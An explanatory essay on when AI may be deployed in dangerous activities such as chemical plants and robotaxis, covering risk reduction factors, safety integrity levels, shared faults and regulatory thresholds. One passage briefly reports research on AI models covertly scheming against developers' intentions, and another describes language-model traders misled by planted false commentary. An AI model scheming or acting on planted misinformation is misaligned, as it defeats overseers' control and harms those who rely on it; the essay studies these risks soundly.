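# Deploying AI in high-risk activities when it must be safer than the process without it

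## Intrinsic risk, protection and the process without AI

Some activities, such as flying airliners, running chemical plants and keeping nuclear weapons ready for use, can kill people or do great damage unless somebody takes precautions. Over many decades, people have protected against these dangers with trained staff, written procedures, alarms and automatic shutdowns, which leave far less risk than there would be without them. AI systems can now do part of the work in many of these activities. One possible rule is to allow this only if the process with AI leaves less risk than the same process without it.

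In a hypothetical chemical plant, a control system regulates the flow of material into a pressure vessel while an operator watches the readings. If the pressure passes a set limit, a separate device called a trip closes the feed valve. If the trip fails, a mechanical relief valve lets the pressure out, and a wall around the vessel, called a bund, contains any spill. The plant has run like this for years without a serious accident. Its owner now proposes to replace the control system with an AI system that adjusts the feed more finely and gets more product out of each batch. The chemicals would be as dangerous as before, and the trip, relief valve and bund would stay in place. The owner has to find out whether this change would make the plant as a whole more dangerous.

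### Hazard, risk and what protection leaves behind

Safety engineers had terms for most of these ideas long before anyone proposed an AI controller. Many come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which was written for people who draft safety standards. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as flammable liquid under pressure. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A vessel that would burst once in ten years contains the same hazard as one that would burst once in a million years, but its risk is much higher. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticizes writers on AI for often using "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably.

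In Guide 51, the probability of harm, or likelihood, depends on three things: how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event happens, and how far anyone can avoid or limit the harm once it happens. Protection can act on any of the three. Keeping staff out of the yard reduces exposure, the trip makes a rupture less likely, and the bund limits the damage from a rupture but doesn't prevent one.

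Managers often use "risk" more broadly. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares the two meanings and gives priority to Guide 51's for the most capable general-purpose AI, because the main aim there is to protect human life. At the plant, the broad meaning lets managers weigh the extra product from the AI controller against the chance of an explosion, while Guide 51's covers only the explosion.

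Intrinsic risk, which some standards call inherent risk, is the risk of an activity before any protective measures. Residual risk is what remains after them. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, and ISO/IEC want standards writers to review that level when new technology makes improvement affordable. Safety here means freedom from intolerable risk, so a safe plant still carries some risk. ISO/IEC advise writers to avoid the adjective "safe" where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers may take "safe" or "safety" as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

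### Putting numbers on protection

The risk reduction factor is intrinsic risk divided by residual risk. A factor of 1,000 means one thousandth of the risk remains. *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* (Brown, 2000) shows how an engineer works out the factor a plant needs. The method comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety equipment. Brown wrote as a specialist at the UK's Health and Safety Executive.

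Risk is the frequency of the hazardous event multiplied by its consequence. A trip makes the event rarer and leaves the consequence as it was, so the consequence cancels out:

required factor = frequency without protection ÷ tolerable frequency

The trip's permitted probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed, is one divided by that factor. Suppose the vessel would burst once every 5 years without protection, and the regulator and owner will tolerate one burst in 10,000 years. The required factor is then 2,000, so a trip working alone may fail at most once in 2,000 demands.

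A second layer of protection lowers the requirement on the first. If the relief valve also prevents a burst and fails only once in 100 demands, it reduces the risk by a factor of 100, and the trip needs to reduce it by a factor of only 20. Multiplying the factors assumes that the two layers fail independently. They don't if, for example, a careless maintenance crew disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

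IEC 61508 groups these requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The measure is the probability of failure on demand for protection expected to be needed less than once a year, and the hourly rate of dangerous failure for protection that is needed more often or works continuously.

| Level | Failures on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
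|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A trip that has to provide the whole factor of 2,000 therefore falls in SIL 3, while a trip that shares it with the relief valve needs only SIL 1. The bottom row is also a limit. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) does not allow anyone to claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 demands, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, for a single system of any complexity. The standard does not assign a level to any particular function; the engineers on each project derive it from their own risk assessment.

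A SIL 3 label on a program largely reflects how people built it, and doesn't require anyone to have observed it running through thousands of emergencies. Metal parts wear out at random, and engineers can measure how often. Software fails because of errors in its design or specification, and it will fail the same way whenever the same conditions recur. According to the IEC standard, the probability of such systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. A developer may still claim the target figure after meeting all the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling faults.

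That makes the label hard to transfer to AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report on AI in safety equipment, found that mature safety standards did not cover AI and that some banned it. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I with existing standards. Class II needs extra methods, and for Class III nobody yet knows of methods that would reduce the risk enough. The report puts deep learning models mostly in Class II or Class III. A fuller specification, the third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, on functional safety and AI systems, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

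### Comparing whole processes

A SIL applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor to the actuator. IEC (2004), an introductory guide to the standard, describes a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover by 5 mm, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. The switch, circuit, contactors, motor and brake must meet SIL 2 together, because the operator can still be injured if the brake is worn, even when the switch works perfectly.

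People are also part of the function. IEC includes any critical action by a human operator in the safety-related system, and Guide 51 lists training, supervision and the organisation of work as risk reduction measures alongside protective devices. The comparison is therefore between the AI-participating system and the non-AI baseline. The AI-participating system is the whole process, including its people, machines and procedures, with an AI component doing part of the work. The non-AI baseline is the same process without that component. An AI controller could hold the pressure steadier than the old one and still make the plant less safe, if operators come to trust it so much that they stop watching the gauges. A mediocre controller could do no harm if a trip catches its mistakes.

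The vessel also shows why the risk reduction factor can mislead when the controller changes. IEC 61508 counts the ordinary control system as part of the unprotected process, so the figure of once every 5 years already reflects the old controller's performance. If the AI controller lets the pressure run too high twice as often, the trip and the relief valve still reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, but they face a demand every two and a half years, and the vessel bursts once in 5,000 years instead of once in 10,000. An engineer who recalculates the factor from the new starting point gets 2,000 again, although the risk has doubled. The comparison therefore has to be between the residual risk with the AI controller and the residual risk with the old one. The Bureau of Indian Standards report puts this situation in usage level C, which covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect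 it indirectly, for instance by raising or lowering the number of demands.

Brown explains that nobody may claim a control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running, unless its designers follow IEC 61508. This limit is meant to stop owners from making optimistic claims about the controller so they can buy a cheaper trip.

### Four jobs for an AI component

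How an AI component can cause or prevent harm depends a good deal on its role. In most proposals, it has one of four roles.

An advisory AI supplies information or a recommendation, and a person decides and acts. At the plant, it might suggest that the operator cut the feed. Advice can still be safety-critical. The IEC's examples of safety-related systems include a decision support tool whose wrong results would affect safety.

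An AI used for checking examines what people or other machines have done and raises an alarm if, for example, one pressure sensor has drifted away from the others. The Bureau of Indian Standards report treats diagnostic functions like this separately from automated decisions, and says the evaluation varies with whether safety depends on the diagnosis or the diagnosis is one small contribution among many.

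An AI that acts under supervision carries out the action itself while a person stands ready to step in. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, distinguish two arrangements, with examples from clinical trials. With a human in the loop, a researcher confirms or corrects the AI's choices as it selects participants. With a human on the loop, the AI processes reports of non-serious side effects itself and passes cases it cannot handle to a person. They reserve the second arrangement for low-risk systems. Supervision can also add risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards report gives the case of a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road, cannot see why the automated car is driving so cautiously, and takes over.

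An AI that acts alone does the whole job, and no person is expected to intervene in time. Someone may still have the final say over what the system is for, and Kandikatla and Radeljić call this person the human in command. An AI in any of the four jobs can have a human in command, but a manager's power to withdraw the AI next month does not prevent an accident that happens in seconds, such as a vessel bursting.

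The AI's job does not determine how much protection depends on it. An AI acting alone could regulate the feed, with the trip and the relief valve as backup. It could also replace the trip, and if it then failed, only the relief valve would prevent a burst.

### Dangerous activities and the legal "high-risk" class

Intrinsic risk depends on the activity and the place where people carry it out, not on the choice of AI model. In IEC's example of a rotating blade, it depends on whether the injury would be an amputation or a bruise, and on whether somebody lifts the cover many times a day or less than once a month. ISO/IEC point out that an employer can train workers and insist on protective equipment, which nobody can do in a private home, so the same product can leave different risks in the two places. A general-purpose language model has no intrinsic risk figure of its own, because it can be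 used for activities as different as drafting a letter and advising on the feed to a pressure vessel. Khlaaf argues that assessors cannot assess the risk of such models until somebody specifies the operating conditions, because the models have too many possible uses. An AI component can bring new hazards into an activity, but those count towards the residual risk of the process with AI.

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is close to Guide 51's definition (quoted in Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*). However, a system falls into the Act's "high-risk" class because EU product safety law already covers the product or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, not because someone has calculated its risk. The harms that the legislators had in mind include violations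 of fundamental rights as well as injuries.

The class is therefore mixed. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include AI in robot-assisted surgery and safety components in transport, and software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. A biased CV sorter can do people serious wrong without endangering anyone's life.

A system can also lose its high-risk classification while the activity it is used in remains just as dangerous. Providers and deployers of a listed system may declassify it if they judge that it poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this invites "risk hacking", in which a company picks the measurement method that gets it the lighter rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027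 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Providers will then have to keep residual risk at an acceptable level, though Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating that risk in either the Act's impact assessment or the Commission's guidelines.

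## What the condition demands, in numbers

If the AI controller at the hypothetical plant lets the pressure run too high twice as often as before, the plant needs better protection just to stay as safe as it was. A short calculation with illustrative figures shows how much better.

### The factor a process with AI needs

Let D be the number of hazardous events a year that would become accidents if nothing stopped them. Protection in the process without AI reduces that number by a factor F_N, so D/F_N accidents a year still happen. An AI component adds d such events a year, and protection in the new process reduces the total by a factor F_A, which leaves (D + d)/F_A accidents a year. Suppose for now that every accident does the same amount of harm, so we can compare risks by comparing numbers of accidents.

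One more quantity, k, is the share of the old risk that the process with AI may leave. A no-worse standard, which only forbids an increase in residual risk, sets k to 1. A margin standard that demands ten times less risk sets k to 0.1. The AI passes if

(D + d)/F_A ≤ k × D/F_N

Rearranging this gives the factor that protection must reach:

F_A ≥ F_N × (1 + d/D)/k

For the pressure vessel, D is 0.2 a year, the AI controller adds another 0.2, and F_N is 2,000. The protection factor would have to rise to 4,000 to keep bursts at one in 10,000 years.

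In this example, D is 1 a year and the baseline has one accident per 10,000 years, so F_N is 10,000. The AI adds one hazardous event every two years, so d is 0.5. The table compares this process with one that has the same hazards and AI, but whose old protection stopped only nine in ten hazardous events.

| | Strong baseline | Weak baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline factor, F_N | 10,000 | 10 |
| Accidents without AI | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 years |
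| Hazardous events a year with AI | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Factor needed to be no worse | 15,000 | 15 |
| Factor needed to be ten times safer | 150,000 | 150 |

With the strong baseline, a tenfold margin would require reducing risk by more than a factor of 100,000, which is the most that IEC 61508 lets anyone claim for a single protection system. The owner would need at least two layers of protection, and good evidence that no single cause could make both fail. With the weak baseline, a single SIL 2 device would be enough.

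The condition isn't necessarily hard to meet in a very dangerous activity, because intrinsic risk enters the formula only through d/D. If D were 100 a year instead of 1, with the same d and an F_N of 10, the AI would need a factor of only 10.05. Good existing protection makes the condition hard to meet, because it leaves so few accidents that even a handful of new ones would outnumber them.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, cites work by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Their training method cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That is a more than tenfold reduction in a behaviour, not in accidents. A method that reduced accidents by the same factor would achieve most of a 15-fold reduction but fall far short of a 15,000-fold one.

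### The hazards AI brings with it

The size of d depends on kinds of failure that the old process did not have. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes several. Learned components make errors at significant rates, partly because sensors miss things and partly because the methods are statistical. Training tends to trade accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so errors increase wherever the rare cases are more common. This often happens when a hospital with many rural patients installs an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients. A model can also rely on accidental clues, as one did when it told bears from dogs by the snow in the background. Learned controllers can become unstable, and stickers on real objects can fool vision systems.

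Engineers can add a detector that raises an alarm in unfamiliar situations, but a learned detector makes errors of its own. It works only if the training data varied in every way that will matter later, and the National Academies found that nobody can check this before deployment. An estimate of d made before deployment may therefore leave out events that nobody thought to put in the data.

An AI can also cause harm without malfunctioning. For example, an AI controller could follow its specification exactly and still wear out a valve by adjusting it all day. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes an evaluation method, not yet validated in practice, that separately counts harm from failures, intended behaviour and misuse. All three kinds of harm belong in d.

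Existing protection may also work badly against new hazards, since engineers designed it for other events. F_A is an average over both kinds of event. Suppose the protection in the strong-baseline process still stops all but 1 in 10,000 of the old events, but misses 1 in 100 of the new ones. The old events then cause 0.0001 accidents a year and the new ones 0.005, which makes 51 times as many accidents as before. Even if the AI prevented every one of the old accidents, protection would still have to stop all but 1 in 5,000 of the new events to match the original accident rate. In the weak-baseline process, which had 0.1 accidents a year, the AI could offset the same 0.005 by preventing one old accident in twenty.

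### Lower total risk, or benefits greater than hazards

The inequality compares the total risk of the process with AI to the total risk of the process without it. People often argue instead that AI's benefits should exceed the new hazards it brings. The two tests can be equivalent. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the risk of the new system minus the risk of the baseline. The risk with AI is the old risk, minus the accidents the AI prevents, plus the accidents it causes, so marginal risk is negative exactly when the AI prevents more accidents than it causes.

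But this holds only if "benefits" means accidents prevented and "hazards" means accidents caused, both counted after protection and across the whole process. Suppose an AI prevents 0.6 hazardous events a year of the old kind and adds 0.5 of a new kind, a net reduction of 0.1. The old trip would have caught all but 1 in 10,000 of the events the AI prevents, so the AI prevents only 0.00006 accidents a year. If the trip misses 1 in 100 of the new events, the AI causes 0.005 accidents a year, more than 80 times as many as it prevents.

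Benefits other than safety, such as the extra product from each batch, do not count here. Under Srivastava's method, a business benefit cannot justify a prohibited harm.

A margin standard also requires more than a small surplus of accidents prevented over accidents caused. If k is 0.1, the surplus must be at least 90% of the baseline's total accidents.

Chen and colleagues treat risk as a list of separate quantities, including safety, security, privacy, fairness and cost. One system beats another only if it is no worse on any quantity the assessor has selected and better on at least one. An AI that prevented injuries but leaked medical records would be neither better nor worse than the process it replaced, and the assessor would have to say which further tests or assumptions could settle the comparison. This rule is stricter than adding the quantities together, and it doesn't require the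 assessor to decide how many leaked records are as bad as one injury.

### Fewer accidents, but worse ones

Accidents with AI may also differ in how much harm each one does. *Risk Reduction Factor*, by the consultancy Kenexis, measures risk in money. A plant with 0.03 fires a year, at $1 million each, has a risk of $30,000 a year. A safeguard that fails one time in ten reduces this to $3,000, a risk reduction factor of 10. If an AI controller then halved the remaining fires but ran the plant with more fuel in the tanks, so that each fire cost $3 million, the risk would rise to $4,500 a year.

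Let s be the average harm per accident with AI divided by the average without it, and let F_N and F_A count only the reduction in the number of accidents. The requirement becomes

F_A ≥ F_N × (1 + d/D) × s/k

If accidents with AI are three times as bad, the 15,000 in the earlier example becomes 45,000.

This corrected formula still compares averages, and averages can hide a tail risk, which *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) defines as a low-probability risk that can carry large consequences. For example, 1,000 plants might each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance every year of an accident that kills one person, for an average of one death a year across all the plants. Then every plant installs the same AI controller, which removes the old accidents but contains a fault. Once in 1,000 years, on average, some condition sets off the fault in every plant on the same day and kills 1,000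 people, one at each plant. Each plant's yearly chance of a fatal accident is still 1 in 1,000, and the average is still one death a year, so the AI passes with k at 1.

| | Independent accidents | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with ten or more deaths | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average deaths in the worst 1% of years | About 4 | 100 |
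| Chance of 30 years without a death | Practically none | 97% |

An owner looking at a single plant could not see the difference in risk, and anyone who compared thirty years of records would probably conclude that the AI was far safer. Requiring a margin doesn't remove the problem. If the shared fault struck once in 10,000 years, the AI would be ten times safer on average, but the fault could still kill 1,000 people in a day.

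### One fault in every copy

Robotaxis have already failed together. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, some on overpasses, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Gioino compares this incident with one in December 2025, when Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars blocked roads and impeded emergency vehicles during a power cut in San Francisco.

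The San Francisco cars could drive past dead traffic lights. Waymo says in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) that they handled 7,000 of them, but that a car would occasionally request confirmation before going on. In IMPO's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, attributed the trouble to the company's operations, which could not cope with so many cars needing help at once. By his account, the common cause was the support that all the cars shared, and a test of one car on an ordinary day would not have found it.

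Waymo's recall of June 2026 involved scattered incidents, because cars come across construction zones at different times. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported at least 13 cases of cars driving into highway construction zones. All the recalled cars had the fault, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). A shared fault causes a mass accident only if something triggers it in many places at once, as a city-wide power cut can. When the triggers are scattered, identical copies even have an advantage, because the company can learn from the first few incidents and then correct every car, which nobody can do with human drivers.

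Using different models instead of copies of one model may help less than it seems to. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They set aside the part of each response that the gap between the price and the true value explained, and looked at whether the rest moved together. The variance of the average over N models is

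(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance of one model's leftover behaviour and ρ is the average correlation between models. Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment that floor was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021. More capable models were more strongly correlated, and it made no significant difference whether two models came from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from outside trading: models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

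Ross and colleagues then let language models trade in a simulated market. With ordinary news, the models kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. When every model read the same false commentary claiming that the asset was worth 25–30% less than it appeared, the pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The researchers planted this misinformation in every round and ran each condition only three times, so the multiple can't be assumed to hold for plants or cars. Still, the result shows that the same AI can be better than the baseline in normal conditions and much worse in bad conditions that affect all the models at once. An AI that halved the harm on normal days and multiplied it by six on bad days would break even if one day in eleven were bad, but a trial with no bad days would show only the halving.

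One argument against insisting on variety is that it can mean using worse algorithms when a single one is clearly better. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper about decisions such as hiring and lending, finds that information is a real reason to prefer several algorithms over one, provided the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. If the 1,000 plants installed a mixture of inferior controllers, they would have more deaths in most years but a much smaller chance of losing 1,000 people at once.

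That choice needs a separate test for the worst cases, because a comparison of averages cannot settle it. Srivastava asks for the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, such as the failure of a component that many copies share, and does not accept a good average in its place. This test can be used even when nobody can estimate the scenario's probability. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against events deemed unacceptable. Such guarantees are hard to give for current AI models, because developers fit the models to data and cannot fully explain how they work.

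### A bound instead of a best estimate

Engineers can only estimate F_A from tests and operating records, and the estimate may be too high or too low. If a regulator approved every AI whose best estimate reached the required factor, it would approve nearly half of the AIs whose true factor was slightly too small.

Mistakes in the two directions don't cancel out either. Suppose F_A is equally likely to be 2,000 or 38,000. Its average is 20,000, which is above the 15,000 that the strong-baseline example requires. But with 1.5 hazardous events a year, the expected number of accidents is about four in 10,000 years, against one for the baseline, because an F_A of 2,000 adds far more accidents than an F_A of 38,000 prevents.

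The inequality should therefore hold for an upper confidence bound on the risk that remains with AI, which means using a lower bound for F_A. A method for calculating a 95% upper bound gives a result at least as high as the true value 95 times in 100. Srivastava gives a hypothetical test in which 12 of 40 failures cause harm without a safeguard, and 1 of 80 with it. The best estimate is that the safeguard reduces harm by a factor of 24, but dividing the upper bound on the rate of harm with the safeguard by the lower bound without it gives 0.41, a reduction by a factor of only about 2.4. Similarly, the best estimate of the failure rate after 299 trials without a failure is zero, but at 95% confidence the trials show only that the rate is below 1 in 100.

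Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why this uncertainty has to count against the AI. Unlike ordinary software, a learned model gets its settings from a sample of data and makes wrong decisions at some rate, so they would count those errors toward the system's allowance of dangerous random failures. If a process is allowed one accident in 10,000 years and the AI's errors could account for half of that, all other causes combined must stay within the other half.

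Uncertainty about whether protections fail together can matter more than uncertainty about how often each one fails. If one layer fails once in 100 demands and another once in 150, and their failures are independent, together they give exactly the required factor of 15,000. If the better layer fails only when the other has also failed, the factor is 150. Srivastava's rule is to assume a factor of 150 until a test of the process with both layers degraded shows otherwise.

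## Equal safety, a margin of safety or a fixed limit

In the formula for how much protection a process with AI needs, k is the share of the old risk that may remain. Its value cannot be calculated from accident records. Someone has to decide whether the process with AI may be as risky as the old one, or only a tenth as risky, or whether the old process is the wrong standard for comparison. Regulators of railways, aircraft, nuclear power and cars have decided this in different ways.

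### No worse than before

Under the French railway rule GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good"), a new system, such as a driverless metro line, must be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. The new line may therefore have more accidents of one kind, such as passengers caught in doors, if a large enough reduction in another kind offsets them.

Aviation regulators use the phrase "equivalent level of safety". In the United States, an aircraft design that breaks an airworthiness rule can still get a certificate if other features make up for it. Regulators compare it with a design that fully follows the rule, so the baseline is already strict.

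For cars, the best-known version comes from an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, quote its 2017 rule that licensing automated vehicles is unjustifiable without "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks, which engineers now call positive risk balance. The rule literally requires some reduction in harm, but Koopman and Widen read it more loosely, to mean that an automated vehicle should be no less safe than a human driver and ideally safer.

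The best argument for a no-worse standard is that a regulator who rejects a less harmful process lets more people get hurt. The standard also spares the regulator from deciding how many deaths are acceptable. Some people would even accept a technology that is at first less safe than the current process, because they expect early use to make it much safer sooner. Koopman and Widen think the automated vehicle industry comes close to this view. They object that it puts today's road users at risk for a benefit that may never arrive. They point to the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in 2018, long before a death would have been expected at human fatality rates.

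The objection to the no-worse standard is that people may tolerate a dangerous process only because they have no alternative. Equal safety is also hard to maintain over many upgrades. If each of ten successive versions is 5% more dangerous than the one before, a difference too small for most tests to detect, the risk rises by 63% even though every version seemed to pass. Comparing each version with the original process would prevent this drift.

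### Deploying at a small improvement

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND made an influential case for a low safety threshold in *The Enemy of Good*. They modelled US road deaths if automated cars were allowed once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, or only once they were 75% or 90% safer. They varied how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Over several decades, the 10% policy saved more lives than waiting did, with a difference of more than half a million in some scenarios.

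Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, puts US road deaths at about 40,000 a year. If automated cars drove a tenth of all miles and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would prevent roughly 400 deaths a year, so delaying them by five years would lead to about 2,000 more deaths. Deploying the cars earlier could also provide the experience needed to improve them.

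But this assumes that somebody knows the cars are 10% safer. If they are actually 10% more dangerous, the same decision leads to 400 more deaths a year. Koopman thinks no company yet has enough data to draw a credible conclusion about its fatality rate, because fatal crashes are so rare. The model also assumed that the cars would keep improving and spreading after launch, which a bad software update or a public backlash could prevent.

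The RAND argument still influences policy. In its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government argues that too high a standard would delay deployment and its safety benefits. It also cites Waymo's finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, so a 10% improvement may no longer be the relevant case for at least one company.

The argument is also much weaker outside driving. If an existing process kills four people a year, an AI that is 10% safer would save one life every two and a half years, even if it replaced that process everywhere. A short delay to look for new hazards would therefore lead to very few extra deaths.

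### Demanding a large margin

Members of the public often want a safety margin much larger than 10%. Koopman and Widen cite a 2019 survey by Peng Liu and colleagues in which people would tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were about a hundred times as safe. These correspond to k values of 0.2 to 0.25 for toleration and about 0.01 for broad acceptance.

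Newer evidence suggests people don't usually think in such ratios. The UK Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, half of them with non-drivers. Participants broadly accepted a "careful and competent" human driver as the benchmark once they understood that this meant better than average. They described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and knew little about real collision rates. When they discussed particular incidents, they often assumed a careful and competent driver would have avoided them.

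These workshops were small and produced no figure for how much safer a machine should be, but they suggest that a regulator who achieved a tenfold improvement might still face public anger over a single crash that looked easy to avoid.

The difficulty of comparing safety records is a better reason for a margin than opinion surveys are. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania differs by a factor of about five between the safest and most dangerous types of road. An automated car that appears four times as safe as human drivers may only have driven on safer roads. If assessors required it to be at least ten times as safe, they could ignore many such differences, but they would be demanding more than equal safety.

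Requiring a margin of safety can lead to avoidable deaths. A regulator who required cars to be ten times as safe as human drivers would reject one that was five times as safe, even though it would prevent about 3,200 deaths a year if it drove a tenth of US miles. An upper confidence bound on the AI's risk accounts for sampling error with less of this harm, because it tightens as evidence comes in, while a required margin stays the same. A margin is easier to justify for dangers that may be missing from the data, such as a fault shared by every copy of the AI.

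The UK government rejected a standard above "careful and competent" partly because nobody had defined one it could measure. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence also feared that overcautious automated cars would provoke human drivers into driving more aggressively. But a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, cited by the government, found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

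### Fixed limits and reasonable cost

A fixed limit caps the risk regardless of how safe the old process was. For large airliners, regulators want each failure condition that could cause a catastrophe to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour or less, and they do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. Engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts and the independence of backups, because flying one aircraft for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years.

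The limit itself came from a comparison with older airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. Regulators decided that system failures in new designs should cause accidents no more often than that, so they allowed one per ten million flight-hours for all systems together. They then assumed about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them.

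In 1988, the UK's Health and Safety Executive set out risk bands for nuclear power stations. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public is normally intolerable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Some analysts have proposed a similar ceiling on the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear launch.

Between the two bands, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. This means adding protection until the next measure would cost grossly more than its benefit is worth. A guard that costs £10,000 a year and prevents one death every 50 years costs £500,000 per death prevented. The UK government values preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the operator would have to install it. A guard that costs £500 million per death prevented would almost certainly not be required.

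A fixed limit protects people even when the existing process is dangerous, and an operator cannot meet it by choosing a dangerous process for comparison. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue about who should set the limit, drawing on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death a year per 10,000 people, comparable with the everyday risks that people accept. He thought technologists in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide which ones to bear.

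Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over that decision, and have used talk of an arms race with China to justify weaker thresholds, especially for military systems. They criticise a Google DeepMind framework that would base a target on a safety case. In established practice, the target comes from a risk analysis, and the safety case must then show that the system meets it. They also object to promises that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined the term or set a permitted probability. Ziosi and colleagues warn that emerging practices for the most capable AI models may undermine established risk management.

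Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a threshold. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so assessors should treat it like any other safety-critical technology. Suppose an operator at the hypothetical plant would fail to close the feed valve in one emergency out of 20. An AI that fails in one out of 50 would meet a threshold based on the operator's performance. But the trip may fail only once in 2,000 demands, so replacing it with that AI could make failure 40 times as likely.

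The problem in this example is partly the choice of baseline, because the AI replaces the trip, not the operator. Khlaaf and West's objection is harder to apply to driving, where the alternative is a human. A death counts the same whether the cause was a drunk driver or software that mistook a lorry for the sky. Unfamiliar failures are a good reason to test for shared faults and rare catastrophes, but not to ignore how many people the existing process kills.

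### Why fewer deaths may not be enough

In an extreme hypothetical, Koopman imagines that automated cars replace every human driver in the United States and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. All 10,000 victims are children in school-zone crossings, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. The balance of risks is strongly positive, but Koopman doubts that the public would accept this result and thinks people would have good reason to reject it.

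Koopman and Widen therefore want developers to meet several conditions besides lower net harm. One is that AI should not shift risk onto vulnerable people. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who wrote that a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians might be unacceptable, even though it saved 900 lives overall. A European Commission report of 2020 recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before. In the terms used for net risk, this means

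R_A,g ≤ R_N,g for every group g

where R_A,g is the risk to a group with AI and R_N,g is its risk without.

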